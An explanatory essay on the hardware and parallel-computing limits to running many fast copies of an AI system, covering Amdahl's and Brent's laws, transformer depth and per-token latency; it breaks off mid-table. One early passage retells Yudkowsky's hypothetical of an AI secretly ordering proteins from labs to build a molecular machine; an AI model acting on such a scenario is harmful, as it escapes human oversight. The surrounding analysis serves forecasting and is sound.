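# Physical and parallelism limits on running many fast copies of an AI system

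## The arguments from speed and from number

An AI system is software, so unlike a brain, it runs faster on faster hardware, and anyone who has the file can copy it. Many arguments for a rapid "takeoff", a short period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, rest on one or both of these facts. The argument from speed is that a machine as capable as a human researcher could do years of thinking in days. The argument from number is that a company that has trained one such machine can immediately run thousands or millions of copies on the chips it used for training.

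Physics and the structure of work limit both arguments. Chips take time to read memory and exchange signals, they draw power and give off heat, and some tasks consist of steps that must be done in order, however many workers are available. How much these limits matter is a quantitative question, and published figures for how fast a machine could think range from about ten to a million times human speed.

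### Bostrom's fast minds and large populations

The usual terms for these arguments come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, following Bostrom, defines a collective superintelligence as one made up of many smaller intellects whose joint performance across very general domains far exceeds that of anything that now exists. Bostrom also describes a quality superintelligence, which thinks better rather than faster.

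Bostrom's simplest case of speed is a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain, running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reproduces the passage. At 10,000 times human speed, the emulation reads a book in a few seconds and writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are roughly right if the emulation never rests. Four hours at 10,000 times human speed equal about four and a half years, and eight hours at a million times equal a little over 900. Bostrom's best-known image is less accurate. A friend drops a teacup, and the fast mind watches it sink towards the carpet for "several hours", but a one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, which is an hour and a quarter at 10,000 times human speed.

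Bostrom assumes these speed-ups to show what would follow from them. The support for them comes from hardware. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, lists Bostrom's figures, which are that digital components run about ten million times faster than neurons and can communicate about two million times faster.

Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, and new ideas arrive very quickly. In the discussion under the reading guide, a commenter called PhilGoetz objected that Athens produced Aristotle in the fourth century BC with perhaps a few hundred intellectuals. PhilGoetz estimated that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as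 much, so the total hardly changed. Others replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. One of them, who had done experiments on graphene (a sheet of carbon one atom thick), said each experiment was far harder than the last and doubted that science could keep up today's pace if it shrank to its size in the 1700s. Counts of discoveries cannot show which explanation is right, but they give a reason to doubt that progress would grow in proportion to population.

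### Yudkowsky's waiting machines

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, argued that human timescales are a poor guide to what an AI could do because an AI could think much faster than people. Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, imagines an AI that works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and has the resulting proteins delivered by courier as parts for a first crude molecular machine. This takes about a week. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, a week would last about 19,200 years (Yudkowsky gives 19,500), and Yudkowsky suggests that in that time the AI might think of something faster than a courier. Nearly all of the week is spent waiting for laboratories and deliveries, so the argument depends on whether thinking can find a way around such delays.

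Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message*, also from 2008, makes humans the fast thinkers. A signal arrives at one bit per second, and people work out much of its structure within hours. The senders turn out to be slower beings who run the simulation humanity lives in, so humans have ages of their own time to study them and escape. The story assumes the speed-up and explores what careful thinkers could do with it.

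*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a case for the speed-up itself. Transistors, the switches that make up chips, can flip billions of times a second, while even the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times. Suppose that a thousand transistor operations in series do the work of one neural spike. At a billion flips a second, transistors could then do the work of a million spikes a second, 10,000 times the neuron's rate. Yudkowsky and Soares offer this as an illustration of what physics permits. It covers passing on a spike but not the computation by which a neuron "decides" whether to fire. They report no scientific consensus on that computation, though they would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand flips in series.

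### Amodei's country of geniuses

*Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, makes much smaller claims about speed and much more definite ones about number. It describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. The resources that trained it can run millions of instances, which Amodei says matches the size of computing clusters projected for about 2027. Each instance takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. The instances can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do, and Amodei summarizes the whole as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

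In a footnote, Amodei bases his speed estimate on the AI systems of 2024. They could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps 20, which he judged to be 10 to 100 times faster than people. Larger models tend to be slower and newer chips faster, and up to then the two effects had roughly cancelled out. His range therefore assumes that AI systems will keep this speed as they become more capable.

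In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei repeated the definition word for word, then added figures that fit it less well. He asks the reader to imagine "say, 50 million people", all more capable than any Nobel laureate. He writes that AI systems can operate "hundreds of times faster than humans", but the same sentence gives the imagined country only ten cognitive actions for each human one. Fortune (2026) repeated the 50 million figure in its report on the essay. That figure sets up a thought experiment for a national security adviser and isn't calculated from chips. The older claim, of millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, does rest on hardware. Even at its low end, a million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people working without sleep.

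### How a language model produces text

Testing these figures requires some knowledge of how a language model generates text. The model reads and writes tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Training produces its weights, a large set of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, which stay fixed while the model is in use. To generate a token, the chips pass the text through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by its own weights and passes the results to the next layer. One run through the whole stack, called a forward pass, produces a score for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. This loop is called decoding, and it is sequential in two ways, because each layer depends on the output of the layer below and each token depends on the tokens before it.

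When a model reads a prompt, all the tokens are available at the start, so the chips can process many of them in the same pass. This is why the systems in Amodei's footnote read a page ten times faster than they wrote one.

Each new token also depends on the earlier text, through an operation called attention. For every earlier token, each layer has already computed a "key", which determines how relevant that token is to the new one, and a "value", which holds what it contributes. The system stores these keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at every step. The cache grows with the length of the text, and the chips must read it for every new token. Many copies of a model can share one set of weights, but each copy has its own text, so it needs its own cache.

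Suppose that a forward pass takes 20 milliseconds and produces one token for each copy it serves. One copy then writes 50 tokens a second and finishes a 3,000-token report in a minute. If each pass serves 200 copies, all writing different reports, and still takes 20 milliseconds, the system produces 10,000 tokens a second and finishes 200 reports in that minute. Throughput has risen 200-fold, but serial speed, the rate within one copy, is still 50 tokens a second. Writing a single report and then rewriting it ten times, with each version building on the last, takes eleven minutes in either case.

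### Why clock rates do not give thinking speed

The oldest form of the speed argument compares only the clock rate of a chip with the firing rate of synapses. A graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models, has a clock that ticks about a billion times a second. Synapses typically fire between one and a hundred times a second. By this measure, the machine is at least ten million times faster than the brain.

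*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, sets out what is wrong with the division: a GPU completes almost nothing useful in one tick. An A100, a data-centre GPU made by Nvidia, needs about 30 ticks to reach the nearest of its small on-chip memories and 200 to 350 to reach the next. Its fastest possible matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a layer, takes about 4.5 microseconds, or some 6,000 ticks. A multiplication large enough to make good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. A typical large model has around 100 layers, with at least two such multiplications in sequence in each, so that

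100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds per forward pass,

or 50 tokens a second from one copy. At the A100's top rate of 1.41 billion ticks a second, each token costs about 28 million ticks. That is more than the entire ratio between the chip's clock and a fast neuron. The sum even leaves something out, since a large model is usually spread over several chips, and these must combine partial results before the next layer can start.

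Fifty tokens a second is not a physical limit. If an operator left most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle and every multiplication took the minimum 4.5 microseconds, the same chain would take 0.9 milliseconds, giving about 1,100 tokens a second. Faster hardware and better methods have since raised serial speeds well above 50 tokens a second.

The calculation also doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares's version, because theirs concerns machines that someone could build. In the discussion under the essay, an engineer who works on AI chips made a similar case, arguing that a model could run one or two million times faster than a brain if every weight had its own multiplying circuit. For a model of 175 billion weights, the size of GPT-3, this would take about 310,000 times the silicon of an H100, the A100's successor. Someone replied that signals would need time to cross so much silicon, and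 the two did not settle the point. The engineer expected nobody to build such a machine for ordinary use, since slower systems that share their circuits among many users earn far more from the same silicon and power. The clock-rate ratio is therefore at best a distant upper limit for special hardware, and a poor guide to how fast a model thinks on the chips that companies buy.

### From tokens per second to human speed

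The essay goes on to conclude that in no meaningful sense do today's models think faster than humans. Its own figures sit badly with that. A reply in the discussion puts 50 tokens a second at perhaps 20 words a second, against about one for a person typing quickly. At three quarters of a word per token it would be nearly 38. A conversion to human speed takes one line:

speed-up = (tokens per second × 0.75) ÷ (human words per second).

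The problem is the last term. AI 2027, a widely read forecast scenario from 2025, puts human thought at roughly 10 words a second. Other measures of human speed are slower and give quite different results (the rates for speech and reading are typical values).

| Human yardstick | Words per second | Speed-up at 50 tokens/s | Tokens/s for a 100-fold speed-up | Tokens/s for a 10,000-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
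| Fast typing | 1 | 38 | 133 | 13,300 |
| Speech | 2.5 | 15 | 333 | 33,300 |
| Silent reading | 4 | 9 | 533 | 53,300 |
| AI 2027's rate of thought | 10 | 4 | 1,333 | 133,000 |

Nobody has measured thought in words per second, and much of it may not take the form of words. The nearest measurement is of behaviour, which Zheng and Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), estimate at about 10 bits of information a second, while the senses gather about a billion. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so 10 bits a second is about two words, a fifth of AI 2027's rate. Yet the brain may do a lot of computation for each word. The LessWrong essay puts the brain's computing power at 10^15 arithmetic operations a second and a model's forward pass at 10^11 to 10^12 operations. At 10 words a second, a person would then use 10^14 operations per word, about 75 to 750 times as many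 as the model. Estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough. Still, a word of human thought and a word of model output need not represent equal progress on a problem, and a model that makes many false starts is slower than its token rate suggests.

A tenfold error in the human rate causes a tenfold error in every claim about how many times faster than a person a system is, and in every count of how many people a datacentre is equivalent to. Whether Amodei's range of 10 to 100 times human speed was already true in 2024 also depends on that rate. If a page has 500 words, a system that writes one in 20 seconds produces 25 words a second, which falls within Amodei's range only if a person produces between 0.25 and 2.5. By AI 2027's human rate, the same system is only two and a half times as fast as a person.

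Such chips cannot reach Bostrom's figures on any row of the table. Even measured against the typist, a 10,000-fold speed-up requires one copy to produce 13,300 tokens a second, or one every 75 microseconds. The A100's chain of 200 multiplications takes at least 900 microseconds.

### What speed and number can buy

Speed is more useful than number when both are available. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of looking up a fact, which a person running at ten times normal speed does in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching side by side finish only a little sooner than one. Number helps when a task splits into parts, but coordinating the parts takes extra work. In principle, a fast mind can do whatever a comparable group can by taking the parts in turn. But today's hardware supplies number more readily than speed, as the 200 reports show, and it is far from clear how much of the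 work behind a takeoff can be split up. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a 2018 reply to Bostrom, raises the same doubt about the AI's own algorithms. Extra processors speed up a computation only if someone finds a way to divide it among them, which can itself be slow.

How fast can one copy run, and how many copies can run at once on existing chips? How much sooner would a piece of research be finished if the workers were ten times faster, or if there were a million times as many of them?

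## What parallel computing theory says about adding processors

In the 1960s, computer designers could either build one faster processor or connect many ordinary ones. The theory that grew out of that choice applies to anything that works in steps, including copies of an AI system. It gives the shortest time in which a given number of processors could finish a job, and it suggests that extra processors hardly help with some jobs.

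### Amdahl's law

Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, argued for using a single fast processor. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in working programs did "housekeeping", such as managing data, which appeared to be sequential. A special-purpose machine might cut that share to half, but he thought a cut to a third was highly improbable. Even with those cuts, and even if all the other instructions took no time, a program would run only five to seven times faster. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on speeding up parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing speeds up by nearly as much.

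The paper has no equations, but the formula that now bears Amdahl's name is short. Suppose a program takes one unit of time on one processor. A share p of that time goes to work that N processors can divide evenly, and the remaining 1−p goes to work that they can't divide at all. With N processors the program takes (1−p) + p/N, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1−p) + p/N).

As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches a ceiling of 1/(1−p).

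| Parallel share p | 10 processors | 1,000 processors | 1 million processors | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 6.9 | 19.6 | 19.9996 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 91.0 | 99.99 | 100 |

Most of the speedup comes from the first processors added. At p = 0.95, the speedup can't exceed 20. It reaches half that with 19 processors, and going from a thousand to a million adds about 2%. Making every processor ten times faster shortens both the serial and parallel parts of the program, which raises the limit to 200 times the speed of one original processor.

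### Gustafson's reply

Two decades later, Sandia National Laboratories ran three physics simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors and reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, put the serial share of these programs at 0.4 to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200.

The difference arose because Sandia had enlarged the problems to suit the machine. People who get more processors usually use them for a finer grid or more time steps. Loading the program and other serial parts take about as long as before, while the parallel part grows with the number of processors. Gustafson therefore held the running time fixed instead of the size of the problem. Let s′ be the serial share of the time on the parallel machine and p′ the rest. One processor would need s′ + p′N to do the same job, so

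scaled speed-up = s′ + p′N.

With s′ = 0.004 and N = 1,024, this gives 1,020. The two formulas agree, because the serial part would take only about four millionths of the time if a single processor ran the enlarged job, and Amdahl's formula also gives 1,020 for that share. Amdahl's formula measures how much faster a fixed job finishes, while Gustafson's measures how much more work can be done in a fixed time.

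Many AI workloads fit Gustafson's assumption, because a company with more chips can serve more users, test a model on more questions, generate more practice attempts for training or write more separate reports at once. Amdahl's assumption fits jobs of a fixed size, such as producing the next token, fixing one bug that somebody is waiting for or rewriting one report ten times. A research programme contains both kinds of work, since a laboratory can run more experiments side by side but still has to wait for each one to finish.

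### Work, depth and Brent's bound

Amdahl's formula divides a program into one part that splits perfectly and one that doesn't split at all. Most computations are less tidy, so theorists draw them as a graph in which each step points to the steps that need its result. The work, W, is the total number of steps. The depth, D, is the number of steps on the longest chain in which each step needs the one before, also known as the critical path. N processors can't finish in less time than W/N, or in less than D. The mathematician Richard Brent showed in 1974 that they need not take much longer:

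T ≤ W/N + D.

Adding eight numbers, a to h, makes a small example:

| Level | Additions | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a+b, c+d, e+f, g+h | The original numbers |
| 2 | (a+b)+(c+d), (e+f)+(g+h) | The sums from level 1 |
| 3 | The final sum | The sums from level 2 |

Here the total work W is 7 additions and the depth D is 3 levels. Two processors take four steps: two for level 1 and one for each of the other levels. This is within Brent's bound of 6.5. Four processors take three steps, and adding more processors doesn't reduce that. To prove the bound for N processors, note that a level with w additions takes w/N steps, rounded up. Rounding up adds less than one step per level, so the total is less than W/N + D.

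Adding the numbers from left to right also takes seven additions, but each needs the previous total, so the depth is seven and extra processors don't help. Depth therefore depends on the method as well as the problem. For a million numbers, adding in pairs cuts the depth from 999,999 to 20.

Language models show the same contrast on a larger scale. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) consider a 96-layer model and count each layer as one step. During training, the model processes all the tokens of a text in parallel, as it would a prompt, so a text of 32,768 tokens takes 96 steps. Generating a text of that length takes 96 × 32,768 steps, or about 3.1 million. The forward passes require a similar amount of arithmetic in both cases, but generation has 32,768 times the depth.

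### When extra processors reduce output

Brent's bound assumes that processors exchange results instantly and for free. Amdahl had already estimated what sharing costs: two processors with a common memory needed about 2.2 times the hardware of one and did about 1.8 times the work. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, analyses a more general formula, the Universal Scalability Law:

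C(N) = N ÷ (1 + σ(N−1) + κN(N−1)).

C(N) is the output of N processors relative to one. The coefficient σ (sigma) covers contention, the time processors spend queueing for something that only one can use at a time. The coefficient κ (kappa) covers the cost of keeping their copies of shared data consistent. N processors form N(N−1)/2 pairs, so if every pair has to exchange data, this cost grows roughly with the square of N. When κ is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law with σ as the serial share. When κ is above zero, output peaks at

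N* = √((1−σ)/κ)

and each processor beyond that number lowers the total.

With σ = 0.01 and κ = 0.0001, ten processors do the work of 9.1, and a hundred, which is almost exactly the peak, do the work of 33.6. A thousand do the work of 9.0, slightly less than ten do. If better engineering cuts κ to 0.000001, the peak moves to 995 processors, but a million processors still do only about as much work as one.

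Gunther derives the formula from a queueing model in which all the processors send their requests at the same moment. In practice, engineers measure throughput at several system sizes and fit the two coefficients. For example, *A Methodology for Optimizing Multithreaded System Scalability on Multi-cores*, a 2011 guide, applies the law to programs that run many threads on one machine. The coefficients describe a particular system, including how its designers organised it. In Gunther's classification, σ and κ are near zero for parallel text search, but both matter for an online reservation system, which keeps changing shared records. A million copies of an AI writing unrelated reports would resemble the text search. If they all edited one program and each had to follow every other copy's changes, κ would dominate. Splitting them into groups that exchange only summaries would avoid most of this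 pairwise communication.

### Problems that seem to be inherently sequential

Regrouping reduced the depth of addition, but nobody has found a comparable trick for some other problems. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, gives a reason to think none exists. It compares two classes of problems. P contains problems that one processor can solve in a time that grows no faster than some power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. NC contains problems that can be solved in a depth that grows no faster than some power of log n, using a number of processors that grows no faster than some power of n. Adding n numbers is in NC. Liu and colleagues call a problem inherently serial if it lies outside NC, which they write as TC.

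The standard example is the circuit value problem, which is to find the output of a network of logic gates from its inputs. The obvious method evaluates each gate after the gates that feed it. Any computation in P can easily be converted into such a circuit, so a shallow method for evaluating every circuit would give a shallow method for everything in P. Problems with this property are called P-complete. Predicting Rule 110, a row of cells that are each on or off, is also P-complete. Eight fixed rules set each cell's next state from its own state and those of its two neighbours, but the known general methods for finding the row many steps later essentially compute the rows in between.

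Proving that a problem is P-complete shows only that it is inherently serial if any problem in P is. Most theorists believe that P is larger than NC, but nobody has proved it, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework would collapse if the two were equal. Expert belief is some evidence, but there was reason for caution in 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems must take. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the refutation lowered his confidence in the better-known conjecture that P differs from NP from 97% to 95%. His confidence rose to 96% after AI systems proved an algebraic relative of that conjecture. None of these results settles whether P equals NC.

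Even if the conjecture is true, it applies only to the hardest cases as inputs grow. Liu and colleagues note that most cases in practice may split well across processors, and that a parallel method may give an approximate answer good enough to use. The conjecture also rules out only an extreme reduction in the number of sequential steps. Cutting n steps to the square root of n would be consistent with it, and would make a trillion-step computation a million times faster. A company therefore can't work out how many processors are worth buying from P-completeness alone.

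### What a forward pass can compute

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built from the layers and attention described earlier. Each transformer has a fixed number of layers, so every forward pass has the same depth, however hard the problem in the prompt. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the theory, reports that essentially all known results place transformers that write no intermediate steps inside a class called TC⁰. TC⁰ contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of constant depth and moderate size, whose gates may also take a majority vote over any number of inputs. It is a small, highly parallel part of NC.

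Suppose a program must apply a long list of reorderings to five items and report the final order. It can combine the reorderings in pairs, as in the addition example, so the depth grows with the logarithm of the list's length. If the number of layers is fixed, the only known general method is in effect to store the answer for every possible list. Five items have 120 orderings, so there are 120ⁿ possible lists of n reorderings.

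A model can get around this limit by writing out its intermediate steps, a method called chain of thought. Each token adds another forward pass, so the depth of the computation grows with the length of the text. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input length adds little power, while a number proportional to the length itself adds substantial power on sequential problems. With enough steps, transformers can solve every problem in P, because they can record each stage of an ordinary computer's work in the text. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) tested models on four arithmetic problems, three of them inherently serial, and the models solved those three only with chain of thought.

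These theorems mostly concern what a model could compute with some choice of weights, and training may not find those weights. Many of the negative results also assume that TC⁰ is smaller than the classes above it, which is again unproved, but *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites lower bounds by Chen and colleagues that don't need this assumption. It also cites a 2021 test in which the success rate of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain. That fits a limit on depth, but it would also happen if the model had a fixed chance of failing at each operation.

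Repeating a computation doesn't always add serial depth. Diffusion models, common in image generation, start from noise and refine the whole output over many rounds. Liu and colleagues prove that if each round lies in TC⁰, the model can solve only problems in TC⁰, even with infinitely many rounds. The theorem assumes a well-trained model and an output of fixed size. The rounds converge on an answer instead of building a longer chain of computation, which may be why one early diffusion language model did about as well with 32 rounds as with 1,024. A diffusion model that writes many tokens at once may therefore lose serial depth in exchange for speed.

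### The serial scaling hypothesis

Liu and colleagues apply this theory to machine learning. Their serial scaling hypothesis is that progress on many important problems requires more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. These problems include simulating many interacting bodies, making sequences of decisions and answering mathematical questions.

Their argument about mathematics is partly an analogy. A school word problem is a graph of small calculations, similar to an arithmetic version of the circuit value problem, which is P-complete. But a school problem has only a few steps, and P-completeness concerns what happens as problems grow without limit. The measurements they collect are better evidence. In work by Aggarwal and Welleck on four mathematics benchmarks, longer chains of reasoning beat a majority vote among shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens.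 In a simulation of a walking humanoid, a network with eight layers outperformed one with four layers that were 16 times as wide.

Later studies have found support for both sides. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the best plan, regardless of the plan's length, until it failed completely on the longest plans. The paper presents this as support for the hypothesis. It is good evidence that the model worked through the plans step by step, but a different method might still have found a shortcut. *ParaThinker* (2025) found that exploring several lines of reasoning in parallel was more effective than giving more tokens to a single chain.

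Both patterns can appear in one task. In *Let Me Think!* (2025), models had to work out which points in a network are connected, and one long chain took far less computation than many short ones. Once the chain was long enough, though, extra attempts were a better use of computation than lengthening it further.

Whether one long attempt works better than several shorter ones also depends on the model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared the two approaches using the same total computation. Splitting the computation helped substantially on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and on HealthBench, a medical test. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten attempts than with one. Newer models generally gained less from splitting, so part of the advantage *ParaThinker* found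 may have come from models that made poor use of long chains of reasoning.

*Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) applies the hypothesis to networks that must process their input in order, and describes the resulting chains as close to a worst case for current chips. The chips spend their time waiting for memory and starting one small operation after another. Engineers can reduce that overhead but can do little else to shorten the run.

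### Guessing, searching and checking

Many copies can sometimes replace a chain of reasoning steps by guessing. Suppose a solution consists of 20 successive choices between two options. A single reasoner that can work out each choice needs 20 steps. Copies that skip the reasoning can each try a different sequence, and about a million of them cover every possibility. But 40 choices would take about a trillion copies, and 100 choices more than 10³⁰. Independent attempts by language models run into a similar difficulty. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), once the models have solved the easy problems, each additional problem often takes exponentially more computation.

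Guessing is more attractive when nobody knows a way to reason towards the answer. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Whether a fast one exists is the P versus NP problem, which was still open in December 2026. Processors can check separate groups with almost no communication, so a million of them would search nearly a million times faster than one. But three billion users form about 10^2,228 groups, so each processor would still have about 10^2,222 to check. The obstacle here is the amount of work, and Liu and colleagues accept that their hypothesis has little to add about such problems.

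Checking an answer is often much easier to divide among processors than finding it. To check that 300 people are all friends with one another, separate processors can look up all 44,850 pairs at once. In a fully written-out proof, each line cites the earlier lines it follows from, so one processor can check line 900 while another checks line 12, even if the author needed the first 899 lines to think of line 900. A million copies can therefore check many finished arguments quickly. But if producing one argument takes 30,000 tokens that each depend on the one before, it takes 30,000 times as long as producing one token, however many copies are running.

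## What sets the minimum time per token

The speed of one copy depends on how quickly the hardware can finish a single forward pass. During a pass, the chips spend most of their time reading the model's weights from memory and, when the model is split across many chips, waiting for one another's results. Arithmetic takes very little of the time.

### Reading the weights

A GPU such as Nvidia's H100 keeps a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips beside the processor. The processor's internal memory is far too small to hold a large model, so the processor has to read the weights from HBM again for every pass. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) points out that decoding uses each weight only once per token, which leaves the arithmetic units idle.

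Erdil (2025), in *Inference Economics of Language Models*, gives a formula for the simplest case, a single chip and a short text. If the chip reads and calculates at the same time, the slower of the two sets the pace:

token time = the larger of
(weights × bytes per weight) ÷ memory bandwidth, and
(2 × weights × batch size) ÷ arithmetic speed.

The 2 stands for the multiplication and the addition that each weight requires. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion weights, which fill 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, or one byte, each. An H100 reads 3.3 terabytes a second (TB/s) and can do about 2×10^15 operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Reading the weights therefore takes 21 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one copy takes 0.07 milliseconds. The copy produces 47 tokens a second, and faster arithmetic would not raise that rate. The hardware can easily run many copies at once because about 300 could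 share each pass before the arithmetic took as long as the reading.

The chip must also read the KV cache, whose size depends heavily on the model's design. Patel and Singh calculate that GPT-3 would need a 618-gigabyte cache for a text of 128,000 tokens, far longer than it was built to handle. Its weights take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits. Llama 3 70B needs only 43 gigabytes of cache for a text of that length, compared with 140 for its weights, because groups of its attention heads share keys and values.

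Storing each weight in fewer bits should make reading the weights proportionally faster, but software can prevent much of that speedup. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) measured decoding for a single copy on an L4, a small Nvidia GPU. With 16-bit weights, a step took 62 milliseconds, close to the minimum the memory allows. Four-bit weights should have cut this to roughly 16 milliseconds. One common software method took 59 milliseconds, another took 45, and a third, with code tuned for that generation of chip, took 17.

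### Splitting a layer across chips

Splitting a model across more chips leaves each chip fewer weights to read, but this speeds up a single copy only if all the chips work on the same layer together, which is called tensor parallelism. In pipeline parallelism, each chip holds a few complete layers instead. A token still has to pass through the layers in order, so one copy runs no faster.

Suppose a layer multiplies a list of 8,192 numbers by a matrix of weights. Eight chips can each take an eighth of the list and the weights that go with it. Each chip then computes part of every output, and the true output is the sum of the eight parts. The chips perform an all-reduce, which adds the parts and gives every chip the total. No chip can start the next multiplication until the all-reduce finishes, because that multiplication needs the total.

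Erdil's formula for many chips adds these waits:

token time = layers × reductions per layer × time per reduction
+ single-chip time ÷ number of chips.

The number of reductions depends on how the operator slices the matrices. With a few chips, two reductions per layer are enough. With many chips, it is better to slice each matrix in both directions, which Erdil assumes requires a reduction after each of a layer's four successive multiplications. An 80-layer model then has to pause for 320 reductions per token. If each pause lasted 10 microseconds, the pauses alone would take 3.2 milliseconds per token, limiting the model to about 310 tokens a second in a single sequence, however many chips it used.

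The number of stops also depends on the model's design. In an ordinary layer, the attention step has to finish before the feedforward multiplications can start. Google's PaLM models run the two in parallel, which can reduce the stops per layer from four to two.

### The best number of chips

In the formula above, extra chips would always help a little if the time per reduction stayed the same, but it grows as more chips exchange results. Erdil's simplest version arranges the chips in rings and assumes that a message takes about one microsecond to reach a neighbouring chip. With R chips in a ring, adding up the partial sums takes R−1 hops, and sending the total to every chip takes another R−1. Slicing the matrices in both directions limits each ring to about √n of the n chips.

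Let M be the time one chip would take to read all the weights, and let a be layers × reductions per layer × hop time. Then

T(n) = 2a(√n − 1) + M/n.

The first term rises with n and the second falls. The total is lowest where the extra waiting from one more chip equals the reading time it saves:

a/√n = M/n², which gives n* = (M/a)^(2/3).

Putting n* back into the formula gives the minimum time per token:

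T_min = 3a^(2/3) × M^(1/3) − 2a.

For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits on H100s, M is 42.4 milliseconds and a is 80 × 4 × 1 microsecond, or 0.32 milliseconds.

| Chips | Waiting (ms) | Reading (ms) | Total (ms) | Tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 10.6 | 11.2 | 89 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 | 154 |
| 26 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 235 |
| 100 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 162 |
| 400 | 12.2 | 0.1 | 12.3 | 82 |

A setup with 26 chips is fastest, and 400 chips are slower than four. The last rows overstate the slowdown, because an operator with hundreds of chips would replace the rings with a branching tree, in which delays grow more slowly. Even so, a company can't make one copy arbitrarily fast by adding more of the same chips.

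For large models the −2a term hardly matters, so the minimum time grows with a^(2/3) and M^(1/3). Halving the hop time speeds up token generation by about 59%, while doubling the memory bandwidth speeds it up by only 26%. Erdil concludes that, for short texts, delay between chips limits speed more than memory bandwidth does.

Adding layers also raises the minimum time more than adding width does. The number of weights in a model grows roughly with its number of layers times the square of its width, so the minimum time grows in proportion to the number of layers but only with the two-thirds power of the width. Larger models tend to be both deeper and wider. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of the number of weights, as it roughly did in one well-known family of models, the minimum time grows with the square root of the number of weights, so a model with a hundred times as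 many weights has ten times the minimum time per token.

Google's best published times for PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights were 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Starting from the smallest model's time, the square-root rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two. That is close for such a crude rule, but Erdil warns against making too much of the match because several effects the rule leaves out happen to cancel. The rule also applies only to dense models, which use every weight for every token. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many blocks of weights. The chips can skip the blocks a token doesn't use, so a single copy of a very large model may need to read fairly few weights per token.

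### NVIDIA's limit study

Erdil's model describes chips on sale in 2024. Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Inference*, asked how fast near-future hardware could go with excellent engineering. Their model, called LIMINAL, has the same structure:

token time = the larger of arithmetic time and memory time + exposed latency.

Memory time is the size of the weights and KV caches divided by the combined memory bandwidth of all the chips. Exposed latency is delay that cannot overlap with other work. It comes mainly from three synchronisations per layer, each taking 1.5 microseconds in a large system and 0.2 microseconds in one with fewer than 16 chips. The researchers took these delays from fast specialised hardware rather than the GPUs that served language models at the time. They also assumed that chips fetch data from memory perfectly on schedule and that software adds no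 delay.

The study compares five kinds of chip. The baseline resembles one die (a single piece of silicon) from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100's. The last column below follows from the memory sizes.

| Memory | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Capacity per chip | Chips needed to hold Llama 405B at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
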